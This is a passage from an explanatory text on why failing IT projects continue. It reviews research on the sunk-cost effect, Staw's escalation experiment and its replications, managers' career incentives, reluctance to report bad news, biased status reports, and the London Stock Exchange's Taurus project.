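The percentage complete, in the last column of the table, is the least useful figure for deciding whether to continue. It rises every quarter, which looks like slow progress, but the column before it shows that the team is no closer to finishing than it was two years earlier. Managers can judge whether a project is nearly done by comparing how much known work remained at each of the last few reviews. If that amount is not falling, the percentage complete is a poor guide to when the project will end.

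### How large the sunk-cost effect is in IT projects

In *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects*, Wang and Keil (2007) combined the results of 20 laboratory experiments. They found a large sunk cost effect overall and a stronger one in experiments about IT projects. Researchers comparing two groups usually call an effect large if the averages differ by at least 0.8 standard deviations.

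The difference between IT and other projects is suggestive, but the experiments were not designed to be compared. Keil's group ran several of the IT experiments, and the scenarios in those may have differed from the others in ways unrelated to software. *A Meta-Analysis of the Sunk Cost Effect on Project Escalation* (Wang and Keil, 2005), an earlier version of the same analysis, also reports that results varied more between experiments than chance differences between participants could explain.

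A larger meta-analysis, *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* (Roth, Robbert and Straus, 2014), combined 100 results from studies published between 1976 and 2013 and found a smaller effect. The average effect was 0.58 standard deviations for decisions about using something already paid for, such as a ticket, and 0.44 for decisions about putting more money into a project. An effect of 0.44 means that about two-thirds of people with a high sunk cost would be more willing to continue than the average person with a low one.

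The effect varies widely around that average. For project decisions, Roth and colleagues estimated that the true effect varied between studies with a standard deviation of about 0.8, even after allowing for differences such as participants' age and background. If the true effects follow a bell curve, the sunk-cost effect would be absent or reversed in more than a quarter of studies. The average is therefore a poor guide to how strongly sunk costs will influence a particular steering committee.

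The sunk cost effect seems to depend on how long ago the money was spent. People felt less bound to use something they had paid for long ago, but in project decisions the effect was stronger when a long time had passed since the first investment. IT projects often run for years, so they may be more exposed to the effect, and waiting will not necessarily help managers get over a loss. Familiarity with economic decision-making did not clearly protect people, although the estimate for project decisions was in that direction.

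The effect seems to extend beyond American students. Roth and colleagues found no significant difference between studies from North America and those from elsewhere. In 2000, Keil and an international team published matched experiments from Finland, the Netherlands and Singapore about a troubled software project. Participants in all three countries were more willing to continue when more money had been spent on the project, although some other influences on their decisions may have depended on culture.

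### Failed replications and evidence from real decisions

Most of this evidence comes from people imagining that they have spent money, and experiments with real money have given much less consistent results. In *Sunk cost in investment decisions* (Negrini, Riedl and Wibral, 2020), participants made a first investment and then decided whether to add a second. Higher sunk costs made them less likely to continue, the opposite of the usual effect. The researchers did find the usual effect with hypothetical scenarios.

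Roth and colleagues mention two other well-known null results. In a computer game where players paid to sail to islands and dig for treasure, most ignored the cost of the voyage when deciding whether to keep digging. In a large field experiment in Zambia, households that had paid more for a water purification product did not use it more.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Ichiba and Stalinski (2025), in *To the Depths of the Sunk Cost*, call the effect empirically elusive and argue that the traditional test, giving some buyers a discount, may not produce it. In their model, the effect depends on where people stand relative to their reference point. Someone who pays less than they expected may feel they have gained something, and then has no loss to make up for. That would help explain weak results in experiments like the theater one, but not the reversal that Negrini and colleagues found.

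For project decisions, Roth and colleagues found larger effects in surveys and field studies than in scenario experiments, which suggests that the effect is not limited to hypothetical decisions. Real projects also differ from laboratory games in ways that could matter, such as how long they last and how closely people identify with them, so results from students answering a questionnaire may not carry over unchanged to managers spending a real budget.

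The classic scenarios may also not all measure the same thing. *On the Low Reliability of Sunk Cost Vignettes* (2025) tested this with 395 people. In the first experiment, participants answered seven of Arkes and Blumer's questions. If the questions measured one general tendency, people who honored sunk costs in one should tend to do so in the others. The answers agreed only weakly, with a reliability of 0.57, while researchers usually want at least 0.7. In a second experiment with a wider range of scenarios, reliability was below 0.2.

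A flaw in the first experiment may have lowered its score. At least one of the seven questions was Arkes and Blumer's comparison case, in which the company has not spent anything yet, so answering yes is not a sunk-cost error. The second experiment's result is harder to dismiss. Sunk costs can still have an effect when reliability is low, because a group can become more willing to continue on average even if different people are swayed in different scenarios. But low reliability does cast doubt on the idea that some managers are generally prone to sunk-cost errors and that an organization could identify them with a short questionnaire.

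The evidence is weaker for effort than for money. Bogdanov et al. (2026) describe the findings on mental effort as mixed, and note that a series of direct replications failed to reproduce an earlier result. It is therefore uncertain whether years of hard work make a development team reluctant to abandon a project in the same way that money already spent does.

The best evidence from real business decisions comes from company takeovers. *In Too Deep* (Guenzel, 2025) studied deals in which the buyer had agreed to pay with a fixed number of its own shares. If the stock market rose between agreement and completion, those shares were worth more, so the buyer paid more. The buyer could no longer back out, and a general rise in the market was little guide to whether the acquired business was a good one to own. UNSW BusinessThink's *How sunk costs affect firms’ investment decisions* gives the final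 sample as 558 observations from acquisitions between 1980 and 2016.

Companies that happened to pay more for an acquisition were less likely to sell the business later. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of these chance cost increases reduced the rate of sales by 8 to 9 percent. The effect was modest, but it appeared among experienced executives making large decisions with real money. It was concentrated in the years when the chief executive who had made the acquisition was still in office. Nearness to completion cannot explain the effect, because the deals were already complete. Keeping an acquired business is closer to keeping an incumbent IT system than to finishing a new one.

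## Managers' responsibility, reputation and careers

In Guenzel's takeover study, the sunk-cost effect appeared mainly while the chief executive who had made the acquisition was still in office. This suggests that it matters who made the original decision. The executive may be unable to accept having made a mistake, or may recognize the mistake but expect to suffer for admitting it. Psychologists have mostly studied the first explanation, and economists and accounting researchers the second.

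### Staw's experiment

In *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, Staw (1976) asked about 240 business students to play a financial executive at a fictitious company. Over ten years, annual earnings in its two divisions, Consumer Products and Industrial Products, had fallen from about $15 million each to a small loss. In the first part of the exercise, set in 1967, the company gave one division an extra $10 million for research and development. In the second part, set in 1972, the students divided another $20 million between the two divisions as they liked.

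Staw varied who made the first decision and how it turned out. Some students chose the division themselves, while others learned that somebody else had chosen it. Some then saw figures showing that the chosen division's losses had grown while the other division had recovered, and the rest saw the reverse. In the first set of figures, the chosen division lost $4.16 million in the fifth year and the other earned $1.28 million.

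Students who had made the first choice themselves gave their division an average of $13.0 million out of $20 million after bad results, but $9.2 million after good ones. Bad results had a weaker effect on students who had inherited the choice.

Staw attributed the difference to self-justification. A bad result threatens people's belief that they are competent, so they put more money into their original choice in the hope that it will eventually succeed and restore that belief. People who inherited the choice lack this motive because the result doesn't reflect on their own judgment.

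Two simpler explanations fit the results less well. Students might have thought that the money should go to whichever division was struggling, but then it should not have mattered who made the first choice. Or those who chose a division may have had good reasons to believe in it, and still believed in it after five bad years. In that case they should have been even more generous after good results, yet they gave a successful division less than half of the money.

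Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993) point out in *Escalation Bias* that students in the experiment could not work out which division would earn more from the investment. The students could have defended either choice, so the experiment does not show that giving the failing division $13 million was a mistake. In one of the versions that Armstrong and colleagues ran themselves, 61 percent of the students said afterwards that they would have liked more information.

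### Attempts to repeat the result

In *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm* (1986), Ming and Alan Singer repeated only the condition where Staw had found the strongest effect, in which students were responsible for the first choice and then received bad news. Their 96 participants put 46 percent of the money, or $9.2 million, into the failing division. Participants with some personality types cut its funding after the bad news, while others split the money about evenly.

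Armstrong and colleagues used Staw's original case materials but changed the decision to one about advertising or product design. Across seven comparisons with 365 students, participants reinvested an average of 54.1 percent in their first choice after bad results and 55.2 percent after good ones. In two of the comparisons, students reinvested more after bad results, as Staw had found, but neither difference was statistically significant. All the students had made the first choice themselves, so the experiments did not test whether responsibility changes how people react to bad results.

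One possible reason for the difference is that research takes longer to pay off than advertising, which would make people more patient with it. Armstrong and colleagues tested this by describing the same five periods of results as years to some students and as quarters to others. If patience were the explanation, escalation should have been stronger with quarters. They found no consistent difference between the two groups.

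Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, stayed closer to Staw's original experiment. They kept the research and development decision and varied both responsibility and results, with about 50% more participants than Staw. People gave slightly more money to successful products, but who had made the first choice had no detectable effect. Staw had also asked the responsible students to write a short justification of their decision, a step this study left out. Writing it might have strengthened their commitment, but Armstrong and colleagues also asked students to explain their choices and still found no effect.

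Later attempts have been less negative. Two experiments that Schultze and Schulz-Hardt published in 2022 gave mixed results, and *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), for which the researchers registered their plans in advance, reports partial support for Staw. (Researchers have also repeated the experiment on a language model, in Barkett, Long and Kröger's *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025).)

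Experiments with other designs give more support to the idea that responsibility increases escalation. *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996), a study of 257 undergraduates, found that responsibility for the outcome added to escalation but was not necessary for it. *Vicarious Entrapment* cites several studies in which people escalated less when they had no personal responsibility, including two on personnel decisions. In 1982 Max Bazerman and colleagues found that people who had promoted an employee in a role-playing exercise judged that employee's later poor performance more kindly than people who had not. In 1988 David Schoorman found a similar bias among real supervisors rating employees they had helped to hire.

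Responsibility probably does make some people more committed, but Staw's result is a poor guide to how much. Staw found a large difference, $4 million out of $20 million, while the closest replications mostly found little or no difference.

### Justifying a decision to oneself or to others

Keil and colleagues distinguish psychological self-justification, in which people try to prove their competence to themselves, from social self-justification, in which they try to prove it to others. Someone who only needs to save face could still privately believe that the project is a mistake.

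Staw's experiment does not separate the desire to justify a decision to oneself from the desire to justify it to others. The students wrote their names on the case materials, and those responsible for the first decision also had to explain it, so they may have been trying to look consistent to the researchers. Frederick Fox and Staw studied outside pressure more directly in 1979. They had participants play administrators with insecure jobs whose policy had met resistance, and found that these "trapped administrators" were more committed to their earlier course.

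Observers seem to reward persistence. In *Staying the Course*, Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021) asked 429 American adults to judge a chief executive who had finished 90 percent of a new product when a competitor launched a better one. The scenario is much like Arkes and Blumer's plane project. People rated an executive who finished the inferior product as more honest and better-intentioned than one who stopped, by about 0.4 standard deviations on each measure.

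In a second experiment, 602 people could send part of a small cash bonus to someone they believed had made this decision. The researchers tripled the amount sent, and the recipient could return some of it, so sending money was a sign of trust. People sent 60 percent of their bonus to those who had continued and 47 percent to those who had stopped.

It is less clear whether people continue in order to earn this trust. In the third experiment, 1,589 participants made the decision themselves, and those who knew that an observer would see it were no more likely to continue. Dorison and colleagues suggest that people may have absorbed other people's standards so thoroughly that an actual observer makes no difference. *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects* reports that people did persist more when a partner could see their decisions, but the researchers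 had not predicted this result and it needs repeating.

It is also uncertain how far these results apply to a company's board. Observers rated the persistent executive's ability only slightly higher, and the difference was not statistically significant. A board deciding whether to promote someone presumably cares about ability at least as much as good intentions.

### The reputation model

Managers may also continue out of self-interest. *Escalation Errors and the Sunk Cost Effect*, published in 1989 by the accounting researchers Chandra Kanodia, Robert Bushman and John Dickhaut, presents a model in which managers continue bad projects even though everyone involved is rational.

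Their argument starts from the fact that a company cannot observe a manager's talent directly and has to infer it from the manager's decisions. Talented managers choose good projects more often. Once a project is under way, the manager learns how it is going before anyone else. Stopping it, or switching to an alternative, reveals that the first choice was wrong. The company then lowers its estimate of the manager's talent and decides pay and promotion accordingly. A manager who continues the project keeps this information private, at least for now.

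Suppose that half of a company's 100 managers are talented. Talented managers choose a good project 80 percent of the time and the others 40 percent of the time. Talented managers will then run about 10 bad projects and the others about 30. When a manager stops a bad project, the board's estimate of the chance that they are talented therefore falls from 50 percent to 25 percent. If everyone with a bad project keeps quiet and continues, the board knows that about 40 projects are bad but not which ones, so its estimate for each manager stays at 50 percent.

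This changes if the board sees the same reports as the manager. The board then already knows that the project is bad and has lowered its estimate to 25 percent. Stopping reveals nothing new, so continuing would not protect the manager's reputation. According to the model, bad projects continue because the manager has private information, and they should stop once that information is shared.

Two of the model's creators later tested this idea in the laboratory. In the experiments reported in *The Role of Information Asymmetry in Escalation Phenomena* (Berg, Dickhaut and Kanodia, 2009), escalation depended heavily on whether one side knew more than the other. The researchers find this encouraging because a company can change who knows what, and what it pays people for, more easily than it can change human psychology.

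### How a manager can gain while the company loses

Return to the invented project, which needs another $25 million to produce a system worth $50 million and has a 40 percent chance of success. Finishing it is worth −$5 million to the company. Suppose the manager is the only person who knows this, and that stopping now would cost them $300,000 in lost raises and promotions. If they continue and the system works, they lose nothing. If it fails, they lose $400,000, because the failure is bigger and more people notice. The manager's expected loss from continuing is

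0.6 × $400,000 = $240,000

which is $60,000 less than the cost of stopping. The manager does better by continuing, although the company pays about $83 for every dollar the manager saves.

Delay makes the problem worse. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the manager will have moved to another employer before the failure becomes known, and so will escape the blame. Continuing would then be better for the manager even if the system had only a 10 percent chance of working. The manager's expected loss would be 0.9 × 0.5 × $400,000 = $180,000, well below the $300,000 loss from stopping, while the company could expect to lose $20 million.

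In the original example, the company could change the manager's mind by raising the penalty for a late failure above $500,000 or by lowering the cost of stopping below $240,000. Lowering the cost of stopping is probably safer, because a heavier penalty would also give the manager a stronger reason to hide a failure.

### Harrison and Harrell's experiments

In a 1993 experiment, Paul Harrison and Adrian Harrell asked people to imagine managing a project that was no longer expected to be profitable for their company. Some were told that they had private information about the project's prospects and that ending it would damage their reputation and career. They were more willing to continue the project than participants who faced neither condition.

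The 1993 experiment combined private information with a career penalty, so it could not show whether both were needed. The same researchers varied them separately in a study published in 1994 and found that people were most inclined to continue when both were present. This fits the reputation model, in which a career penalty gives managers a reason to hide bad news and private information lets them do so.

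Other researchers found that career incentives alone do not determine whether managers continue a failing project. In 1997 David Sharp and Stephen Salter found that these incentives influenced North American managers much more than Asian ones. Peter Booth and Axel Schulz reported in 2004 that managers were less willing to continue a failing project when the company in the scenario had a strong ethical culture.

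These experiments also made the incentives unusually plain. Participants read how stopping would affect their careers and then said what they would do, with no real career at risk. The results show that many people will follow such an incentive when they see it, but not how often real project managers face one. But the experiments could also understate the effect, because people may be reluctant to admit on a questionnaire that they would put their career before their employer's money.

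### Whose career is at stake

An agency problem can arise at any level of an organization, and the people involved in an IT project have different things to lose.

When a project ends, its manager may lose their position, staff and budget. Project managers usually know more about the state of the software than their superiors do. They also tend to have little financial stake in the company. Keil and colleagues note that top executives often hold significant company stock, while people below them may hold little or none.

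Owning stock can change whether a manager gains by continuing a project. In the example, a manager who owned 1 percent of the company would bear $50,000 of its expected $5 million loss, slightly less than the $60,000 gained by continuing. A manager who owned 2 percent would do better to stop. Few people who run IT projects own close to 1 percent of a large company, so a few shares will not solve the problem.

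An executive sponsor, the senior person who argued for the project and secured its funding, has more stock than the project manager but also more reputation attached to the decision. If the sponsor relies on the project manager's reports, the project manager can hide the state of the software from the sponsor, and the sponsor can then withhold from the board whatever they do find out. "Why failure goes unreported" covers what happens to bad news as it moves up.

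A vendor's incentives depend heavily on the contract. A vendor paid by the hour earns more the longer the work lasts. A vendor on a fixed price loses money on delays and might be glad to leave, unless leaving means refunding earlier payments or facing a lawsuit. Both would rather avoid a public failure that they would have to explain to their next customer.

Elected officials spend public money, so their personal share of any loss is tiny. Cancelling a project gives opponents a definite failure to criticize now, while continuing may postpone the failure until after the next election. But a newly elected official can often gain from cancelling a predecessor's project, because the failure reflects badly on the predecessor. A change of government is therefore likely to stop some failing projects, and perhaps some good ones too.

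### Attachment to the project

People may also simply like a project, whether or not they chose it or stand to gain from it. One sign is that they can react to features unrelated to its prospects, such as its name.

*The Effect of Project Names on Escalation of Commitment* (Benschop, Nuijten and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments on failing information systems projects. In the first, a positive name gave people warmer feelings about the project, and people with warmer feelings were more willing to continue it. In the second, a technological-sounding name had a similar effect on people who readily take to new technology, but other people were less willing to continue a project with such a name.

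In *The Effect of Time-related IS Project Names on Project Escalation* (2025), Benschop, Nuijten and colleagues gave 62 practitioners identical information about a project with quality problems, except that for some its name referred to time. The results supported their hypothesis that such a name draws attention to the schedule and away from other aspects, making people more likely to stick to the schedule when quality problems call for a delay. California's child support officials also put the schedule ahead of quality, but they had money at stake in meeting their deadline.

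The design of these experiments is useful because a name has no bearing on whether the software works, so any effect it has on the decision is a bias. The evidence is still thin, because an experiment with 62 people in two equal groups can reliably detect only a large effect, of around 0.7 standard deviations, and small experiments that find an effect tend to overestimate it. In the first of the 2023 experiments, the link between warm feelings and willingness to continue could also run partly the other way, since people who think a project is worth saving may come to like it more. A neutral name is an easy precaution, but it is unlikely to stop a runaway project.

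Attachment may also grow as a project goes on. Marx and Uebernickel (2025), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, analyzed 270 written reflections by 56 people making a series of decisions in a simulation. They describe four phases of escalation, driven in turn by initial momentum, the path already taken, denial, and the sense that the end is near. If this sequence holds outside a simulation, people's reasons for continuing will change during a project, so the reason they gave a year ago may no longer be the main one.

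### Why it matters which cause is at work

Managers who cannot accept a mistake look much the same from outside as managers who are protecting their careers, because both ask for more money and defend the project to the board. Those who cannot accept a mistake probably believe what they say, while those protecting their careers may not.

Changing the rewards should work best on managers who continue a project out of self-interest. In the example, a guarantee that stopping would cost the manager no more than $200,000 would make stopping the better choice. It would have much less effect on a manager who sincerely expects the system to work, because they would see no reason to use it. Giving the board direct access to test results should also reduce a self-interested manager's incentive to continue, because they could hide less. A self-justifying manager would still argue that the board had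 misread the results.

Replacing the manager should work best against self-justification, because the newcomer did not make the original choice. It also helps against self-interest if the newcomer can blame a predecessor, but not if the company hired them to finish the project and will judge them by whether they do. A newcomer who would lose $300,000 by stopping faces the same calculation as the person they replaced. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon's *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions* tested the idea in a working organization and found only conditional support for making different people responsible for the first decision and later ones.

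Some measures could work against both causes. Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, found that making negative outcomes less threatening was among the most effective ways to reduce people's commitment to a losing course. A less threatening failure is easier to admit to oneself and less damaging to admit to an employer, so this result does not show whether pride or career concerns were holding people back. Guenzel's takeover result is ambiguous in the same way, because a chief executive's departure removes both.

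A manager's private behavior may reveal more about their view of a project than what they tell the board. A manager who promises that the system will be ready by spring while quietly looking for a transfer probably already believes it is failing.

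## Why failure goes unreported and undeclared

Suppose a programmer on the invented project finds that the new system sometimes loses an order when two warehouses update the same record. Fixing this would mean rebuilding the part of the system that stores the data, and the programmer now gives the project a 60 percent chance of failing. The board has to decide whether to spend another $25 million, but it will hear about the fault only if the programmer, a team leader, the project manager and the executive sponsor each pass the news up. Any of them can keep quiet or make the problem sound smaller. Even if the board hears the news, it may ignore it, or accept that the project is in trouble without calling it a failure.

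Team members sometimes don't report a project's problems at all. Confirm was a travel reservation system that a sister company of American Airlines was building with Marriott, Hilton and Budget Rent-a-Car. *Bad News Reporting on Troubled IT Projects* (Park, 2007) says that several team members apparently knew about its technical problems and chose not to disclose them. Confirm ended as a $125 million failure. According to *The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting* (Keil, Smith and colleagues, 2014), senior managers said its true state had surprised them and blamed employees for not telling them.

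### The mum effect

The psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser ran an experiment in which people were more reluctant to pass on bad news than good news, and in 1970 they named this the mum effect. They later suggested that people keep quiet to protect themselves, to spare the listener, or because social norms discourage speaking up.

In 2003 Jeff Smith and Mark Keil applied a model of whistle-blowing to troubled IT projects, in which someone who notices a problem decides whether anyone should report it, then whether they are responsible for doing so, and finally whether they are willing to. A programmer who notices a fault could stop at any of these points. They might think the fault is too rare to matter, expect the testers to find it, or believe that speaking up is right but too risky. Smith and Keil argued that these judgments depend on factors such as the risk to the project, time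 pressure, signs of wrongdoing, and whether the person knows something their superiors do not.

*Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under* (Smith, Keil and Depledge, 2001) describes an experiment on people's willingness to report a failing project. The researchers varied how much damage the failure would do and whether anyone had behaved improperly. According to Park, their model explained 24 percent of the variation in willingness to report, leaving most of it unexplained.

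*The Trouble with Troubled Projects* (2016), by Petter, Randolph and colleagues, repeated the original experiment almost exactly, and its results cast doubt on the model's last step. As in the original study, people who thought someone ought to report the problem felt more responsible for reporting it inside the organization. But those who felt more responsible were more reluctant to tell someone in their own chain of command, which is the route the programmer's news has to take. In the original study, they had been less reluctant. Other experiments, including Park's, have found that responsibility makes people more willing to report, so the reversal may not be typical.

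Park studied blame and deadlines in an experiment. The 159 students whose answers Park analyzed imagined working on a program with a serious fault in one of its two core modules. In some versions, an outside vendor had built the faulty module, while in others the student was responsible for it. The company had promised to deliver the program in either one month or twelve.

Students were more willing to report the fault when they could blame the vendor. They were also somewhat more willing when they felt that time was short, because they felt more strongly that someone ought to report the fault and that it was up to them. Multiplying Park's estimates together gives a rise of about 0.26 standard deviations in willingness to report for each one-standard-deviation rise in the sense that the vendor was at fault, and about 0.12 for the same rise in time urgency. The experiment may understate the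 effect of a distant deadline, because even students with a year to go rated the urgency above 5 on a seven-point scale, compared with about 6.4 for those with a month.

If these results hold on real projects, bad news will tend to arrive late. Early in a project, when stopping would save the most money, people have plenty of time to fix a fault quietly and hope nobody needs to know. Faults in the organization's own work will also come to light more slowly than a vendor's. Park, Im and Keil (2008) add in *Overcoming the Mum Effect in IT Project Reporting* that a vendor's faults come out more easily only if the vendor cannot hide them from the client's staff.

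Blaming a vendor may not have the same effect everywhere. It made Americans, but not South Koreans, more willing to report bad news, according to *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* (2014), an MIT Sloan Management Review article that draws on 14 studies. In another of those studies, members of the Project Management Institute considered a hypothetical project that had gone wrong. Trust in their supervisor affected their willingness to expose it more than any other factor the researchers asked about.

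Willingness to report depends on the organization as well as the person. *Why didn't somebody tell me?* describes an experiment that varied the organization's climate and how much the person knew that their superiors did not. Its model explained 38 percent of the variation in willingness to report. Park also studied the climate of silence, a belief among many employees that speaking up is pointless or dangerous. In Park's scenarios, company policies, managers' behavior, and demographic differences between employees and top managers all affected this climate, which in turn affected decisions to report.

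Even people whose job is to report problems can be reluctant to do so. For *Blowing the Whistle*, Keil (1998) interviewed 42 information systems auditors by telephone. Many were unwilling to expose a failing project. One had blown the whistle before and ended up unemployed. Another pointed out that auditors will probably say nothing if they report to the person running the project. Others did speak up, and one got a project stopped because it could have crashed the company's core business processes.

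### Biased status reports

The programmer can report the fault but call it minor, rather than stay silent or tell the whole truth.

In 2007 Andrew Snow, Mark Keil and Linda Wallace estimated that project managers bias 60 percent of their status reports on high-risk IT projects, and that they are about twice as likely to make things look better as worse. Out of 100 reports, about 40 would be too optimistic, 20 too pessimistic and 40 unbiased. *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* presents this as the result of reviewing the records of 56 experienced project managers. Keil and colleagues more cautiously say that the work grew out of a simulation model based on the opinions of a few risk experts and the sample of 56 managers. The 60 percent is probably best read as a rough estimate rather than a count of biased reports.

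A manager might exaggerate a problem to get more money or to take credit for solving it later. These pessimistic reports do not make up for the optimistic ones, because readers cannot tell which kind they are reading. The optimistic reports are also likely to come disproportionately from projects with something to hide.

In a survey published in 2009, Charalambos Iacovou, Ronald Thompson and Jeff Smith asked 561 project managers what they told the executives above them. Only optimistic bias made the reports worse overall, and projects with better reporting performed better. How much managers biased their reports depended directly on the executive's power over them, their trust in the executive, and how well the executive communicated. It depended indirectly on the executive's knowledge of software development and whether the manager and executive worked for the same organization. The survey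 cannot show that bad reporting harms projects, because managers of failing projects have more reason to bias their reports.

*Biased project status reports* (Anandasivam and Premm, 2009) describes a smaller survey, of 91 professionals who had worked on systems for government agencies. Status reports were more likely to be biased on projects that were large, important and short of controls. Project managers said they would be less willing to report honestly on a project that a senior manager had thought up and repeatedly championed.

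Keil, Smith and colleagues interviewed 95 people connected with nine IT projects in one US state, where an independent board had to certify every large project before it could receive money. They found misreporting on eight of the nine. Managers on one project answered only the questions the board's auditors asked, and called this "self-censoring." On another, managers removed $500,000 of forgotten costs from the project by calling them operating expenses, and named an official project manager who had nothing to do with the work.

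The board had rated eight of the nine projects green, meaning routine, when the researchers chose them. At least seven of those eight therefore had managers who misreported at some point, though not all seven were necessarily failing.

Closer scrutiny sometimes made the reports less honest. Project staff who thought the auditors were treating them unfairly became more guarded, and the auditors took this as a sign of deception or incompetence and asked for more. On the one project without misreporting, the staff and the auditors had spent time agreeing on what the reports should contain. ("How failing projects are stopped" discusses independent review.)

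### What the board sees after three layers

Suppose the programmer tells the team leader everything, but the team leader, the project manager and the sponsor each report a chance of failure one-fifth lower than the one they heard. They might do this by leaving out a detail or adding that the team has solved similar problems before.

| Who is reporting | Reported chance of failure | Apparent value of finishing ($ million) |
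|---|---:|---:|
| Programmer | 60% | −5.0 |
| Team leader | 48% | +1.0 |
| Project manager | 38% | +5.8 |
| Executive sponsor | 31% | +9.6 |

To the board, finishing the project appears to be worth almost $10 million more than stopping it, when finishing would lose $5 million. Nobody in the chain has changed the estimated chance of failure by more than 12 percentage points. Finishing is worthwhile whenever that chance is below 50 percent, so the team leader's adjustment alone is enough to reverse the decision. If the company marked projects red above 50 percent and green below 35 percent, the project's status would change from red to yellow to green as the programmer's estimate was passed up the chain. Dr. Dobb's, a magazine for programmers, called this a "green shift."

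Honest mistakes can add to the problem. *A Framework for Assessing the Reliability of Software Project Status Reports* (2015) models the difference between a project's true and reported status as a combination of error, when a manager misjudges the project, and bias, when the manager makes it look better than they think it is. In the model, the two together can produce very large differences, depending heavily on the bias. If the programmer had mistakenly put the chance of failure at 50 percent, the board would have seen 26 percent and an apparent gain of $12.2 million.

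A board that knew about the three reductions could reverse them and get back to 60 percent. But it would also read an honest report of 31 percent as 60 percent, and cancel a project worth finishing. An honest sponsor who saw this happen would have a reason to understate the risk too.

### The deaf effect

The programmer could also bypass the managers and warn the board, but the board might well ignore the warning. *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* describes an experiment in which 60 students judged a negative report after reading about the person who had written it. Those who thought the writer was not credible were more likely to see the report as irrelevant and ignore it. A follow-up study found that people also pay less attention to someone whose job does not include giving such warnings, which puts a programmer at a disadvantage compared with an auditor or a risk manager.

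Executives do not always listen to auditors either. One auditor told Keil that executives had not believed how serious a problem was, partly because the project manager and the heads of IT and operations were telling them something different. Another kept sending reports to more senior people until the company took the auditor out to lunch and ended the relationship. An auditor with experience of several companies had never seen an audit report stop a computer project.

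Nuijten, Keil and Commandeur (2016), in *Collaborative partner or opponent*, argue that managers are more likely to listen to a warning from someone who seems to be helping than from someone who seems to be looking for mistakes. Two related scenario experiments suggest that how managers see the person warning them also affects how well other measures work. *Does the Organization Power help Internal Auditors to Reduce the Deaf Effect for Risk Warnings?* reports that backing from top management made no significant difference overall. It helped auditors whom managers saw as opponents, but may have hurt those seen as partners. In *Nudging with Descriptive Social Norms*, managers were more likely to listen when the warning mentioned what other people usually do, especially if it came from a partner.

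These experiments asked people what they would do in an imagined situation, so the effects may differ when a manager's own project is at risk. In *Partners or opponents*, Nuijten, Keil and colleagues (2019) found that after managers ignored a warning, some auditors acted more like inspectors and others more like consultants, and that this choice affected their later relationship with the managers.

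Ignoring a warning can be reasonable. Suppose the company's auditor warns about 80 percent of failing projects and 40 percent of sound ones. The board has heard from the sponsor that the chance of failure is 31 percent. After a warning from this auditor, it should raise its estimate to 47 percent, at which finishing the project is still worth $1.5 million. If the board had started from the true figure of 60 percent, the same warning would have raised its estimate to 75 percent, and it should have stopped the project. The managers below the board have in effect kept it from acting on the warning, even though it responds correctly to everything it hears. A more selective auditor, who warned about only 10 percent of sound projects, would raise the board's estimate from 31 to 78 percent and could still get the project stopped.

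The sponsor, the head of IT and the head of operations may all tell the board that the project is fine. If they all rely on the project manager's report, the board has only one opinion but may count it as three.

Bad news can also reach one group of decision-makers and not another. When the US government's health insurance website failed at its launch in October 2013, a White House spokesman said nobody had anticipated the size of the problems. A consulting firm had warned about many of them in late March, and some senior White House officials had heard about its report in April. Some lawmakers said that Congress was still hearing in September that the project was on track. (Warnings about a system already in use can go unheeded too, as they did with Robodebt, an Australian debt-recovery scheme that a later section covers.)

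### Why known trouble is not called failure

Even if everyone from the programmer to the board agrees about the facts, they may not agree that the project has failed. Failure is clear when an ordering system must process 10,000 orders a day without losing any, but much harder to establish when the goal is a "modern ordering platform", because people can always point to some way in which the system is modern.

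Managers can also change a clear target. The state board that Keil, Smith and colleagues studied regularly let managers restate project milestones and completion dates, although it usually wanted an explanation. The managers of a public safety system had done this several times by the time it was five years old and had cost more than $25 million. Once the board accepts a completion date 18 months later, a project that is 18 months late counts as on schedule. Revising a plan is often sensible, but it becomes a problem when people compare progress only with the latest plan and forget the original.

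Partial delivery can also hide a failure. Managers on one of the state's projects met their deadlines by removing functions from each release without reporting the cuts. Managers on another reported unfinished work as complete and moved the rest into a "phase 2" and a "phase 3," outside the auditors' view. On a third, the state had paid out half of the vendor's budget for a tenth of the functions. At that rate the full system would have cost five times the budget, but managers could truthfully have reported that the first functions were in use. California's technology chief made a similar point about the counties already running the child support system.

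Outside commitments make it harder to admit failure. The public safety system had no obvious replacement, and without an upgrade the state was likely to miss federal reporting requirements. A senior official told the researchers that failure was "simply not an option." A contract that is costly to cancel can have a similar effect. Officials who have publicly promised a system can call a delay a setback, but if they cancel it they have to explain why they broke their promise.

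### The Taurus project

All of this happened during Taurus, a London Stock Exchange project to replace paper share certificates with electronic records. The Exchange wanted to speed up settlement, the transfer of money and shares after a trade. In 1987 heavy trading had almost overwhelmed its paper system. *Riding a tiger* (Drummond, 1998) reconstructs the project from interviews, documents and press reports.

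The original idea for Taurus was simple enough to build in six months. But parts of the securities industry wanted different things and none would compromise, so the Exchange combined 17 designs into one. An investment banker repeatedly asked what Taurus was and never got a satisfactory answer. Without an agreed description of the system, nobody could say for certain that the project was failing to produce it.

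The industry wanted Taurus within 18 months, by October 1991. To save time, the technical team started building before it had finished the design. It also bought a software package called Vista, which was not designed for British settlement. The Exchange budgeted £4 million to adapt it, but had spent more than £14 million by the time the project ended, and the work was still far from finished.

A group of industry representatives met every month to monitor progress. Each time, they asked whether the project had advanced, and the technical team said that it had, but that it was no closer to finishing because the end kept moving. Software that stays 90 percent complete follows the same pattern.

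The mum effect, the reluctance to pass on bad news, explains little of what happened on Taurus. One member of the monitoring group did not think anybody was hiding information. The technical team were optimists who could not believe the system wouldn't work. Early in the project, another member drew graphs comparing planned with actual progress. At one point the graphs implied that Taurus would never be finished, and later that it would be ready in 1995.

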